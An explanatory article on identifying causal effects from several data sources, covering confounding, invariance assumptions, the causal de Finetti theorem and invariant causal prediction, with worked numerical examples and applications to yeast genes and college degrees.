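# Identifying causal effects from several data sources

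## Why one data source may not settle a causal effect

The causal effect of a treatment on an outcome is how the outcome would change if someone intervened and set the treatment to a different value. A treatment is anything an intervention could set, such as a drug, a year of schooling or the length of a text. Most data, however, are observational. Patients, doctors or customers chose the treatment, and whatever influenced their choice may also have influenced the outcome. Statisticians have worked out conditions under which observational data still identify the effect. When one dataset doesn't meet those conditions, data from several sources, such as hospitals, periods or experiments, can sometimes identify the effect together, provided that some parts of the process that generated the data differ between sources while others stay the same. The problem also arises in artificial intelligence,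 where developers train reward models, which score a language model's responses, on collections of human preferences.

Comparing treated and untreated patients can mislead when the treated patients were sicker to begin with. *Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, gives an example with 20 invented heart patients. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died (54%); of the 7 who did not, 3 died (43%). Transplants look harmful here only because more of the transplant patients were in critical condition (9 of 13, against 3 of 7). Among critical patients, two thirds died with or without a transplant, and among the rest, a quarter died either way. Weighting these rates by the make-up of the whole group (12 critical, 8 not) gives a death risk of 50% whether everyone or no one receives a transplant, so the transplant has no effect on average.

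The patient's condition is a confounder, a variable that influences both treatment and outcome. If nobody had recorded it, it would be a hidden confounder, and an analyst would have only the 54% and 43% figures.

A structural causal model makes "set by intervention" exact. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a review of the field's main formal frameworks, use the example of a job-training programme:

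L = f_L(e_L)
A = f_A(L, e_A)
Y = f_Y(L, A, e_Y)

L is a person's education and motivation, A is 1 for people who enrol and 0 for the rest, and Y is later employment. A mechanism is one equation together with its noise distribution. An intervention replaces the equation for A with A = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The average of Y in the altered system is E[Y | do(A=1)], and the average causal effect is E[Y | do(A=1)] − E[Y | do(A=0)]. The conditional average E[Y | A=1] is a different quantity because it describes people who chose to enrol, who tend to be more motivated.

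The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged is usually called autonomy. Wang and colleagues point out that it can fail, because giving a patient a treatment may change how that patient behaves or reports symptoms, which would change f_Y.

The average causal effect is a property of the model, while the data show only the distribution of the measured variables. A quantity is identifiable if all models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the full data distribution give it the same value. Because this definition refers to the full distribution, it assumes unlimited data. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), a thesis on causal learning, separates identifiability from estimation, which concerns how closely a finite sample can approach a quantity already known to be identifiable. A larger sample helps with estimation but can't make a quantity identifiable.

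Proving identifiability directly from the definition is often impractical, because it requires comparing every pair of models that agree on the data. Disproving it is much easier, because two models that produce the same observed distribution but different effects are enough (*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects*, 2024).

### The three usual assumptions

With a single observational source, analysts usually rest their case on consistency, the absence of hidden confounding, and overlap. Together these give the formula

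average causal effect = E_L{ E(Y | A=1, L) − E(Y | A=0, L) },

which is the calculation from the transplant example: compare treated and untreated people within each level of L, then average the differences over the whole population.

Consistency means that the outcome of a person who happened to receive treatment *a* is the same as it would have been if somebody had set their treatment to *a*. This requires the label *a* to refer to a single treatment. The standard counterexample is the effect of obesity, defined as a body-mass index above 30, on heart disease. A person can stop being obese through exercise, surgery or illness, which affect the heart quite differently, so "the effect of obesity" has no single value. Consistency in its usual form also fails when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. For example, a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours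 were vaccinated. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) argues that violations are probably common and proposes bounds on the resulting bias for analysts who cannot rule them out.

No hidden confounding means that, among people with the same L, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. When this fails, the formula still gives an estimate, but it mixes the treatment's effect with the confounder's influence. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example from training reward models, where users often write the prompts and then judge the responses. Medical experts ask niche questions, which draw responses full of jargon, and experts also like such responses more than other people do. If the dataset doesn't record who is an expert, jargon will look more attractive to the general user than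 it is.

Overlap, also called positivity, is the condition that every relevant combination of treatment and covariates occurs with positive probability. If every critical patient had received a transplant, there would be no death rate for critical patients without one, and the average in the formula could not be computed. *Methodological Foundations of Modern Causal Inference in Social Science Research* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a state changes its rules on sports gambling and a researcher wants to know the effect on suicide risk among residents. The law covers everybody in the state, so its data contain no untreated residents. Any answer then requires a further assumption, such as that a neighbouring state shows what would have happened without the change.

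Identification and efficient estimation require different versions of overlap. *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations* (2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which every treatment probability is above zero, from a strong version, in which every treatment probability stays above some fixed positive number. Given the other two assumptions, the weak version is enough for identification, but efficient estimation needs the strong one. For example, if one person in ten thousand in a group goes untreated, the group has an untreated death rate, but a sample of ordinary size will include almost no untreated people from whom to estimate it.

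The obvious defence against hidden confounding is to measure more covariates, but this puts overlap at risk. The more an analyst knows about each person, the better they can predict who gets the treatment, and for some groups the prediction becomes almost perfect. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that, in several settings, the strong version of overlap forces the average difference in covariate means between the treated and untreated groups towards zero as the number of covariates grows, which is close to the balance expected in an experiment. Hernán and Robins call the identifiability conditions "often heroic", which seems fair.

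### Four effects that fit the same data

What happens when the confounder stays hidden is easiest to see in a linear model. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, study one with a treatment T, an outcome Y and a hidden confounder U. In a simple version it reads

T = U + e_t
Y = bT + gU + e_y.

For example, T could be hours of job training, Y later earnings and U motivation, each measured from its average so that all means are zero. The noise terms U, e_t and e_y are mutually independent and Gaussian. An intervention that raises T by one unit raises Y by b on average, so b is the causal effect. The coefficient g is the direct effect of motivation on earnings.

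Let U and e_t have variance 1. The data on T and Y then have these features:

Var(T) = 1 + 1 = 2
Cov(T, Y) = 2b + g
Var(Y) = 2b² + g² + 2bg + Var(e_y)

Because T and Y are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, these three numbers determine their entire distribution, so there is no further pattern for a more sophisticated method to find.

If b = 1, g = 2 and Var(e_y) = 1, the covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and the variance of Y is 2 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 11. If b = 2, g = 0 and Var(e_y) = 3, the covariance is 4 + 0 = 4 and the variance of Y is 8 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 11. The two models produce exactly the same data, but an hour of training is worth twice as much under b = 2 as under b = 1.

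Suppose an analyst regresses Y on T. The slope converges to Cov(T, Y)/Var(T) = 2, with a standard error of about 0.12 for 100 people and about 0.0012 for a million. More data makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be about twice the true effect if b = 1 rather than 2. Records of T and Y also cannot show whether there is a confounder, because they are consistent both with confounding and with g = 0, which means no confounding.

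Nor are 1 and 2 the only candidates. With both variances still at 1, matching the covariance requires g = 4 − 2b, and matching the variance of Y then requires Var(e_y) = 3 − 2(b − 2)². A variance cannot be negative, so every b from about 0.78 to about 3.22 fits. That is at least an interval, and it excludes zero. But the interval depends on knowing that U and e_t each supply half of the variance of T, and with U hidden nobody would know that. Let U supply 1.6 of the 2 units instead, and a model in which training does nothing fits as well:

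| b (the effect) | g | Var(U) | Var(e_t) | Var(e_y) | Var(T) | Cov(T, Y) | Var(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |

Giving U a still larger share allows any value of b, including negative ones. So without outside knowledge of the variances, a single Gaussian source cannot determine even the sign of the effect.

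### Ways out with a single source

The most direct remedy is to measure U. The covariance of U with Y is 3 in the table's b = 1 model and 2 in the b = 2 model, so we could tell the models apart if we had a record of U. But motivation cannot be recorded directly. Suppose a questionnaire yields a score Z = U + e_z, where the error e_z has variance 1. If b = 1, a regression of Y on T and Z gives a coefficient on T of 5/3, so adjusting for the score removes only a third of the bias.

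Randomising removes the problem. If a lottery sets the hours of training, T no longer depends on U, and the regression slope equals b. Often, though, such a lottery isn't feasible. In Hernán and Robins's heart transplant example, an ethics committee would be very unlikely to allow scarce hearts to be assigned at random, patients would know which group they were in, and doctors would have to make treatment decisions years before the results arrived.

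An instrument is a naturally occurring substitute for random assignment. It is a variable that affects the treatment, is unrelated to the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Distance to the nearest training centre might be an instrument for training, but not if motivated people move closer to the centre or if jobs cluster around it.

The last remedy is to assume something about the form of the model. Gaussian variables are the worst case, because means, variances and covariances exhaust what there is to know about them. Skewed noises leave further traces in the data, and most of the rival models cannot reproduce those. One of them always can, though. Substituting the equation for T into the equation for Y in the b = 1 model gives

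T = U + e_t
Y = 3U + e_t + e_y.

We cannot tell from the data which of U and e_t is the confounder and which is the treatment's own noise. If their roles are swapped, the same two lines describe a model with an effect of 3 and a confounder coefficient of −2, whatever distributions the noises have. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) gives the general form of this ambiguity and shows that the set of possible effects is identifiable. In the example, non-Gaussian noise would therefore narrow infinitely many possible effects to 1 and 3, which still leaves the effect uncertain by a factor of three.

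Non-Gaussian form can finish the job when it comes with a proxy, such as the questionnaire score Z. Kivva, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2023), in *A Cross-Moment Approach for Causal Effect Estimation*, assume a proxy that depends only on U and its own noise and has no part in producing Y. If U is skewed, the ratio of the average of T²Z to the average of TZ² shows how strongly U acts on T relative to Z. In the example that ratio is 1, and the effect follows from covariances alone:

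b = (Cov(T, Y) − Cov(Z, Y)) / (Var(T) − Cov(T, Z)) = (4 − 3)/(2 − 1) = 1.

The method uses higher moments when the third moments are zero. If T, Y and Z are jointly Gaussian, the effect is provably not identifiable, even with the proxy.

Nonlinear mechanisms can also help. The survey *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues for models with correlated Gaussian errors. In these models, effects are identifiable in all but exceptional cases if the mechanisms grow more slowly than a straight line. I would not rely heavily on such conditions in applied work, because they concern the exact shape of functions that nobody has observed in isolation. According to the survey, a relationship can lose its additive-noise form just because the analyst left out an intermediate variable.

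Using a second data source requires a different kind of assumption. Suppose we also have records from another city, where one mechanism of the model differs, perhaps because the programme recruits differently, but an hour of training has the same effect. These records give new values of Var(T), Cov(T, Y) and Var(Y). A rival model must now reproduce both sets of values with a single value of b, changing only the mechanism that differs between the cities, so some rivals that fit the first city's data may be ruled out.

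## What an environment is and what must stay the same

An environment is a labelled source of data whose distribution may differ from that of other sources. The label can stand for a hospital, a city, a year or one arm of an experiment. Every record has a label, each person appears in only one environment, and the records within an environment are independent draws from a single distribution. Under these conditions, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, allow a source to be ordinary observational data, an experiment on a known variable, a disturbance at an unknown point in the system, or observational data from changed circumstances. The analyst doesn't have to know what made the sources differ.

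The job-training example shows why a difference between sources helps. In the first city, Var(T) = 2, Cov(T, Y) = 4 and Var(Y) = 11, and these values fit an effect of 1, 2 or 3 equally well. Suppose the true effect is 1. In a second city, hours of training vary more for reasons unrelated to motivation, perhaps because each training centre sets its own timetable, so that Var(e_t) is 3 instead of 1. The rival models now make different predictions:

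| Model | What differs in the second city | Var(T) | Cov(T, Y) | Var(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, g = 2 | Var(e_t) = 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| b = 2, g = 0 | Var(e_t) = 3 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| b = 3, g = −2 | Var(U) = 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

The data from the second city match the first row and rule out the second row. The result is the same as if an experimenter had added random variation to people's hours.

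The third row also fits the data. In that row, the extra variation in hours comes from motivation, which would have to vary more in the second city than in the first. So the same two datasets imply an effect of 1 if the cities differ in their timetables and 3 if they differ in their populations. A second source therefore helps only if we also assume something about what stayed the same.

### Autonomy and independent mechanisms

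All three rows assume autonomy, meaning that the equation for earnings is the same in both cities even though something else differs. Peters and colleagues trace the idea to Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) and to later work by John Aldrich (1989) and Kevin Hoover (1990). A regression line is generally not autonomous. In the example, the slope of earnings on hours is 4/2 = 2 in the first city and 6/4 = 1.5 in the second, although the earnings equation is identical. The slope depends both on how training affects earnings and on how people come to train, so a change in either can change the slope.

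Judea Pearl calls much the same property modularity. In the published discussion of the paper by Peters and colleagues, Elias Bareinboim stated it purely in terms of interventions. Once a variable's direct causes are all fixed, intervening on anything else does not change that variable's distribution. This version requires weaker assumptions than a full structural causal model. Researchers already knew that a causal model is invariant, and Peters and colleagues used invariance to search for the direct causes, a method called invariant causal prediction.

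The principle of independent causal mechanisms adds a further condition. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, describe the principle as two requirements. Mechanisms do not influence each other, which is autonomy, and they do not inform each other, which means that knowing one mechanism in an environment gives no information about the others. Suppose cities with motivated residents also tend to attract employers who pay well. Changing the recruitment rules would not change pay scales, so autonomy holds. But an analyst who knew how motivated a city's residents were could partly predict its pay scales, so the mechanisms would inform each other.

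To express this statistically, Karlsson and Krijthe give every mechanism a parameter and treat each environment as one random draw of all the parameters. The parameters must be independent of one another, and each must vary between environments. This is a stronger assumption than autonomy, and data from a few cities provide little evidence for or against it.

### Three kinds of invariance

Methods differ in how much they require to stay the same. The most demanding requirement concerns the outcome's whole distribution given its direct causes. For any two environments e and f, and any values x of the direct causes that occur in both,

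P_e(Y | direct causes = x) = P_f(Y | direct causes = x).

Everything else may change, including which covariates cause which. But a source must not raise the outcome's average, make the outcome noisier or alter the effect of any direct cause. Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton, who also discussed the paper by Peters and colleagues, objected that many applications need only the conditional average to be invariant.

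Hidden confounding can make the condition fail even when no mechanism for the outcome has changed. Motivation is a direct cause of earnings, so the condition holds given both hours and motivation but fails given hours alone, which is why the slope moved from 2 to 1.5. Peters and colleagues show that a hidden cause of the outcome is harmless if it is unrelated to the measured direct causes and no intervention affects it or its own causes.

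Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, allow hidden confounding at the price of restricting how sources may differ. Their condition, inner-product invariance, concerns only the covariance between each covariate and the outcome's error. In the training example the error is what remains of earnings after subtracting the effect of hours, and the condition is that

Cov(T, Y − bT) is the same in every environment.

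The covariance between the error and hours needn't be zero. With b = 1, the error is 2U + e_y and its covariance with hours is 2 in both cities. With b = 3, the covariance would differ between the cities, at −2 in the first and −6 in the second, so the condition excludes the third row of the table.

Inner-product invariance holds in linear models if each source only adds something to the covariates, such as a shift or extra noise, that is uncorrelated with the original errors. A source must not change the variance of the hidden confounder or how strongly the confounder affects the treatment. If the second city recruited so selectively that T = 2U + e_t, the covariance would be 4 instead of 2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also show that the condition still holds with random measurement error in the covariates if the error has the same distribution in every source. Measurement error in the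 outcome can differ between sources without violating the condition.

The least demanding condition concerns only the size of the effect. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, call a set of covariates effect-invariant if, among people with the same covariate values, the average effect of treatment is the same in every environment. The average outcome under treatment t then splits into two parts,

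E_e[Y | x, do(T = t)] = ψ(x, t) + ν(x, e),

where only ψ involves the treatment and only ν involves the environment. A source may raise or lower everybody's outcome, but it must not make the treatment work better or worse for people with the same x.

In an example from the paper, the environment e is 1 or −1 and the outcome is Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise. Switching e from −1 to 1 raises everyone's outcome by 4, but the effect of the treatment T at X = x is 1 + x in both environments. On simulated data, a test of the full condition gave a p-value of 0.01 and a test of effect-invariance gave 0.64, so only the full condition was rejected.

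In this example the treatment depends only on X and chance, so there is no hidden confounding. When there is hidden confounding, effect-invariance alone does not identify b. If the two cities share the value of b but may differ in every other respect, any b fits both, for the same reason that any b fitted the first city alone. Whether effect-invariance holds also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. A treatment that lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points everywhere lowers it by the same proportion everywhere only if the baseline risk is also the same.

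The table compares these conditions for different changes in the second city, starting from the model with b = 1:

| Change in the second city | Earnings given hours and motivation | Earnings given hours alone | Covariance between hours and the earnings error | Effect of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours vary more: Var(e_t) = 3 | same | slope 1.5 instead of 2 | same | same |
| Motivation varies more: Var(U) = 3 | same | slope 2.5 instead of 2 | 6 instead of 2 | same |
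| Employers pay everyone a fixed amount more | differs | differs | same | same |
| An hour is worth 1.5 instead of 1 | differs | slope 2.5 instead of 2 | no single b satisfies the condition | differs |

In a linear model whose covariates are exactly the direct causes, all of them measured, each condition implies the next weaker one. With other covariates, a stronger condition can hold while a weaker one fails. For example, suppose the covariates include savings, which are an effect of earnings, and cities differ in how much people save out of the same pay. This difference does not change the distribution of earnings given their direct causes, but it changes the covariance between savings and the earnings error.

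### The causal de Finetti theorem

The independence of mechanisms was for a long time an informal principle. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) derives it from exchangeability, a property of the data. A sequence of records is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable records need not be independent. Tosses of a coin with unknown bias are exchangeable, yet each head makes further heads more likely, because it is evidence about the bias. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that any infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves like these tosses, as if somebody had first drawn a hidden number θ and then drawn every record independently with probability θ of a one.

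Guo and colleagues extend this to pairs. Let X be whether a patient has a certain symptom and Y whether the doctor makes a certain diagnosis, for an endless sequence of patients in one hospital. The theorem assumes that the pairs are exchangeable and that, for every n, the diagnoses of the first n patients are independent of the next patient's symptom, given the first n patients' symptoms. Then there are hidden quantities θ and ψ, statistically independent of each other, such that

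P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

Here θ is the hospital's symptom rate, and ψ is the pair of diagnosis probabilities with and without the symptom. For each hospital, θ is drawn once from the distribution μ and ψ once from the distribution ν, so the formula describes environments with independent mechanisms.

Exchangeability alone does not imply this result, because a hospital's symptom rate could still be linked to its doctors' habits. The conditional independence assumption excludes such a link, so the theorem's conclusion that mechanisms are independent depends on it. The theorem is useful because it replaces a vague principle with a condition on observable variables, which data can contradict.

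The theorem also helps explain why several sources can reveal the direction of causation. Suppose doctors everywhere diagnose 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the symptom, 50% of diagnosed patients have it. In a hospital where 50% of patients have the symptom, 90% of diagnosed patients have it. The probability of a diagnosis given the symptom is the same in both hospitals, but the probability of the symptom given a diagnosis changes with the symptom rate. With data from only one hospital, we would have a single value for each probability and couldn't tell which one is stable.

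Guo and colleagues generalize this result to any number of variables, proving that exchangeable data identify the complete causal graph, which shows which variables directly cause which. Independent draws from a single distribution generally leave several graphs possible. The result requires faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. This excludes cases in which a mechanism never varies detectably between environments.

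In simulations with two variables and two records per environment, the method's accuracy rose to 100% as the number of environments approached 4,000. The simulations used 10,000 environments for graphs of three variables and 100,000 for graphs of four, far more than most studies could collect. The proofs cover categorical variables, and Guo and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to continuous ones. The main limitation here is that the identification result assumes no hidden variables. A later paper, *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), applies the same framework to recovering hidden variables from the raw measurements they produce.

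### Hard cases

If two environments are identical, every kind of invariance holds and the analyst learns nothing. A second city with the same three variances and covariances would leave an effect of 1, 2 or 3 as possible as before. Environments that differ can also be uninformative. Peters and colleagues construct a case in which Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ = −X₂ + noise. One environment is observational, and interventions set X₂ to 0 in a second and X₃ to 0 in a third. If the noise terms of X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution, then Y has the same distribution in all three environments, and a model in which Y has no causes passes the invariance test.

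More often, the differences between sources distinguish some competing causal explanations but not others. Suppose training raises skill, skill raises earnings, and nothing confounds these relationships. If two cities differ only in how much people train, the distribution of earnings given hours of training is the same in both, and so is the distribution given skill. Identifying skill as the direct cause would require data from a city where skill depends on training in a different way. Philip Dawid made this point with a five-variable example when discussing the paper by Peters and colleagues. He added that invariance across the observed sources doesn't justify expecting it in a new source without strong further assumptions.

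A different problem arises when an analyst splits a single dataset into environments using the outcome. In the model with b = 2 and no confounding, suppose the analyst separates people who earn more than average from those who earn less. The distribution of earnings given hours then differs between the groups by construction, so full invariance fails. But a regression gives a slope of about 1.35 in both groups, because they mirror each other. An analyst who checked only whether the slopes agreed would accept an estimate about a third below the true effect. Inner-product invariance does not rule out this estimate either, because hours vary equally in both groups and every candidate value of b passes. Peters and colleagues therefore require that a split not depend on the outcome or anything the outcome affects. If there is a hidden confounder, the split must not depend on that either.

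The same problem can arise without any decision by the analyst if people's outcomes affect which source they enter. Suppose 80% of 1,000 treated patients and 60% of 1,000 untreated patients recover, and a referral hospital takes half of those who don't recover and a tenth of those who do. In the hospital, the recovery rates are 44% with treatment and 23% without, a difference of 21 percentage points. Among the remaining patients, they are 88% and 73%, a difference of 15 points. Full invariance and effect-invariance both appear to fail, although the treatment works the same way on everyone. But the odds ratio is 2.67 in both sources and in the original population, because admission depends only on recovery. If admission also depended on treatment, the odds ratio could change too.

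A source may also change the mechanism that produces the outcome, as when employers in one city pay everybody more. Full invariance then fails for every set of covariates. Peters and colleagues show that, under faithfulness, their search then returns no causes, which is uninformative but not misleading. If the mechanism can have changed in only a limited number of sources, the analyst can look for invariance among the rest, without knowing in advance which those are. Effect-invariance still holds if the source changes only the level of the outcome, but not if it changes the treatment's effect. Hidden confounding makes the problem worse. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) allows the source to act directly on the outcome or on the hidden confounders, but the causal effect is then no longer identifiable.

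Researchers may disagree about whether a source has such an influence. Peters and colleagues divided American pupils into two environments by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, assuming that distance had no direct influence on who obtained a degree. Bhattacharya and Linton objected that labour economists use distance as an instrument because they believe it affects college attendance. The same issue arises with preference datasets whose annotators judged responses by different criteria.

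Finally, an analyst may pool the sources and drop the labels. Under full invariance this creates no bias, because the distribution of the outcome given its direct causes is the same in the pooled data as in each source. But the analyst can no longer compare sources. Merging only some of the sources, and keeping labels for the merged groups, gives each group more data but leaves fewer differences for ruling out rival models. Inner-product invariance also holds after such merging, although Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that the effects of several strong interventions might average out.

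If only effect-invariance holds, dropping the environment labels can create confounding. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both, from 60% to 70% in the first and from 30% to 40% in the second. The first hospital, whose patients are healthier, treats 80% of them, and the second treats 20%. In the pooled records, 64% of treated patients and 36% of untreated patients recover, a difference of 28 points. The hospital affects both treatment and recovery, so it becomes a hidden confounder when the labels are dropped.

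## Finding direct causes by invariant prediction

The job-training example has only one candidate cause. In many studies the analyst has a dozen or several thousand covariates and doesn't know which cause the outcome and which are its effects. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, searches for sets of covariates such that the outcome's distribution given the set is the same in every data source. It then infers that the covariates common to all those sets are direct causes. The method relies on full invariance, so it assumes an unchanged outcome mechanism and no hidden confounding.

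### Testing every subset

The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the covariates, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the covariates that belong to every subset kept.

In a linear model, the hypothesis for a subset S is that a single set of coefficients fits every environment, with errors that are independent of the covariates in S and have the same distribution everywhere. Peters and colleagues test this in two ways. The slower test leaves out one environment at a time, fits a regression to the rest and checks how well it predicts the records left out. The faster test fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals between environments. When S is empty,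 both tests compare the outcome itself between environments.

Several subsets usually pass, and the test results alone don't show which of them consists of the direct causes. But the true set of direct causes, S*, should be among them, so any covariate that belongs to all of them is a direct cause. This argument also gives the statistical guarantee. Let Ŝ be the reported set. Whenever the test keeps S*, Ŝ is an intersection of S* with other sets, so it lies within S*. Therefore

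P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test keeps S*) ≥ 1 − α.

Testing all 8,192 subsets of 13 covariates does not require a stricter level for each test, because only the test of S* matters. Mistakenly keeping another subset can only make the intersection smaller, and as long as S* is kept, the intersection stays within S* even if other subsets are mistakenly rejected.

A similar guarantee holds for the size of each effect. For every subset that the test does not reject, the analyst computes an ordinary confidence interval for each coefficient and assigns zero to the covariates left out. The final interval for a covariate is the union of these intervals. It can miss the true value only if the test rejects S* or the interval computed from S* misses it. Each of these events has probability at most α, so the coverage is at least 1 − 2α.

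With one environment, the reported set is in principle always empty. The distribution of Y cannot differ between environments when there is only one, so the empty set passes, and its intersection with any other set is empty. Each added environment is one more in which the distribution of Y given a subset must be the same for that subset to pass. Some subsets that passed before may now fail, but none that failed before can pass, so the intersection of the passing subsets stays the same or grows. This holds for the true distributions. In a finite sample, dividing the same records among more environments leaves less data in each, so the tests may miss differences they would otherwise have found.

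### A worked example

Suppose hours of training (X1) affect earnings (Y), earnings affect savings (X2), and there is no confounding:

X1 = e_1
Y = X1 + e_Y
X2 = Y + e_2.

In the first city, all three noise terms have variance 1. In the second, hours vary more, so that Var(X1) is 4. The analyst has records of all three variables from both cities but doesn't know which causes which. With unlimited data, the four subsets give these results:

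| Subset | Coefficients, first city | Coefficients, second city | Residual variance, first city | Residual variance, second city | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 | 5 | reject |
| {X1} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | keep |
| {X2} | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 | reject |
| {X1, X2} | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | keep |

The slope of earnings on savings is Cov(Y, X2)/Var(X2), which is 2/3 in the first city and 5/6 in the second.

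The last row may be surprising, because savings are an effect of earnings. For a person whose hours are known, savings give information about e_Y, the part of earnings that training does not explain. The difference X2 − X1 equals e_Y + e_2, and the two terms have equal variance, so the best guess of e_Y is half the difference. This gives the prediction X1/2 + X2/2 for earnings. The formula depends only on the variances of e_Y and e_2, which are the same in both cities, so the subset {X1, X2} is invariant. An analyst who chose the invariant subset with the smallest residual variance would wrongly conclude that savings raise earnings. The intersection of {X1} and {X1, X2} is {X1}, which is the correct set of direct causes.

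Now suppose savings are also noisier in the second city, with Var(e_2) equal to 3. The best guess of e_Y there is only a quarter of X2 − X1, so the coefficients for {X1, X2} become 3/4 and 1/4, and the test rejects this subset. The slope for {X2} is now 5/8, close to the 2/3 of the first city, but the residual variance is 15/8 instead of 2/3, so the test rejects {X2} too, leaving only {X1}.

The reported set is {X1} in both cases, but the second change makes the estimated effect of training much more precise. The confidence interval has to cover both 1/2 and 1 when {X1, X2} also passes, but only 1 when {X1} alone passes.

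### When the method finds every cause

The guarantee limits false claims, but it doesn't ensure that the method finds anything. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear Gaussian models without hidden variables, unlimited data reveal all the direct causes under any of these conditions:

- For every covariate there is an environment in which an experimenter has set that covariate alone to a fixed value different from its usual mean.
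- For every covariate there is an environment that changes the noise of that covariate alone, by altering its variance or adding a shift.
- There are only two environments, but in the second the noise of every covariate is multiplied by its own random factor, and these factors are independent and have continuous distributions.

In each case an observational environment is also available, and no environment intervenes on the outcome.

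The proof for fixed values shows why each covariate needs its own intervention. Suppose a subset passes the test although it lacks a direct cause and its coefficients are not the causal ones. Its residual then consists of the outcome's own noise plus some multiple of at least one covariate. At least one covariate in the residual does not affect any of the others there. In the environment that sets this covariate to an unusual value, the residual's mean shifts because no other term changes to offset it. The residual's distribution therefore differs between environments, so the subset could not have passed.

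Intervening on every covariate is difficult and not always necessary. By a second theorem, if one direct cause is affected by all the other direct causes, a single environment that intervenes on it is enough, except when the coefficients take coincidental values. Suppose schooling and training both raise earnings, and schooling also affects how much people train. If a second city differs only in training, leaving out schooling makes the slope on training change between the cities, so every subset that passes includes both. If schooling and training were unrelated, the subset containing only training would also pass, and the method would report training alone.

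Interventions on effects of the outcome are less useful, because they can show that those variables are not causes but do not identify the causes. Intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others does not help.

### Yeast genes and college degrees

The first large application used data on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. To judge whether gene A affects gene B, they left out the strain without A, because they needed it to check the answer, and the strain without B, because deleting B changes the mechanism that determines B's activity.

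For each gene, they first picked ten candidate causes with a standard prediction method, then tested subsets of up to three. They set the significance level so that the chance of any false claim would be at most 1% if all the assumptions held. A claim that gene A affects gene B counted as correct if deleting A pushed the activity of B into the lowest or highest 1% of its usual range. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion, so eight random guesses would include fewer than one correct pair on average.

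The method returned eight pairs that could be checked against the deletion strains, and six were correct. Four other methods, based on correlations or estimated causal graphs, each had at most two correct pairs among their eight highest-ranked. The result depended on a further requirement that at least one subset fit the data well. When Peters and colleagues relaxed this requirement, the method returned 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

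Two errors in eight claims are more than we would expect if the risk of making any error were 1%, so some assumption probably failed. However, Peters and colleagues note that chance variation in a single deletion experiment could also make a correct claim look wrong. The criterion also can't distinguish direct from indirect effects. The method found very few effects. The 1,479 deleted genes give about nine million pairs, and at a rate of 9.2%, more than 800,000 of them have an effect, though many of these effects are presumably indirect.

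The education study covered 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The outcome was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree, and the 13 candidate causes included test scores, family income and the parents' education. The two environments were pupils who lived near a four-year college and pupils who lived farther away, the division that Bhattacharya and Linton disputed. Of the 8,192 subsets of candidate causes, 1,565 passed the invariance test, and the empty set did not. The 90% confidence intervals excluded zero for two covariates: a higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it.

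A covariate's interval can exclude zero only if the covariate is in every subset that passed. Only 2,048 subsets contain both of these covariates, so about three quarters of those passed and every other subset failed. The comparison between near and far pupils therefore gave information about these two covariates but almost none about the other eleven. There was also no experiment to check the answer against. Test scores and degrees may share causes that nobody measured, such as a pupil's health or motivation.

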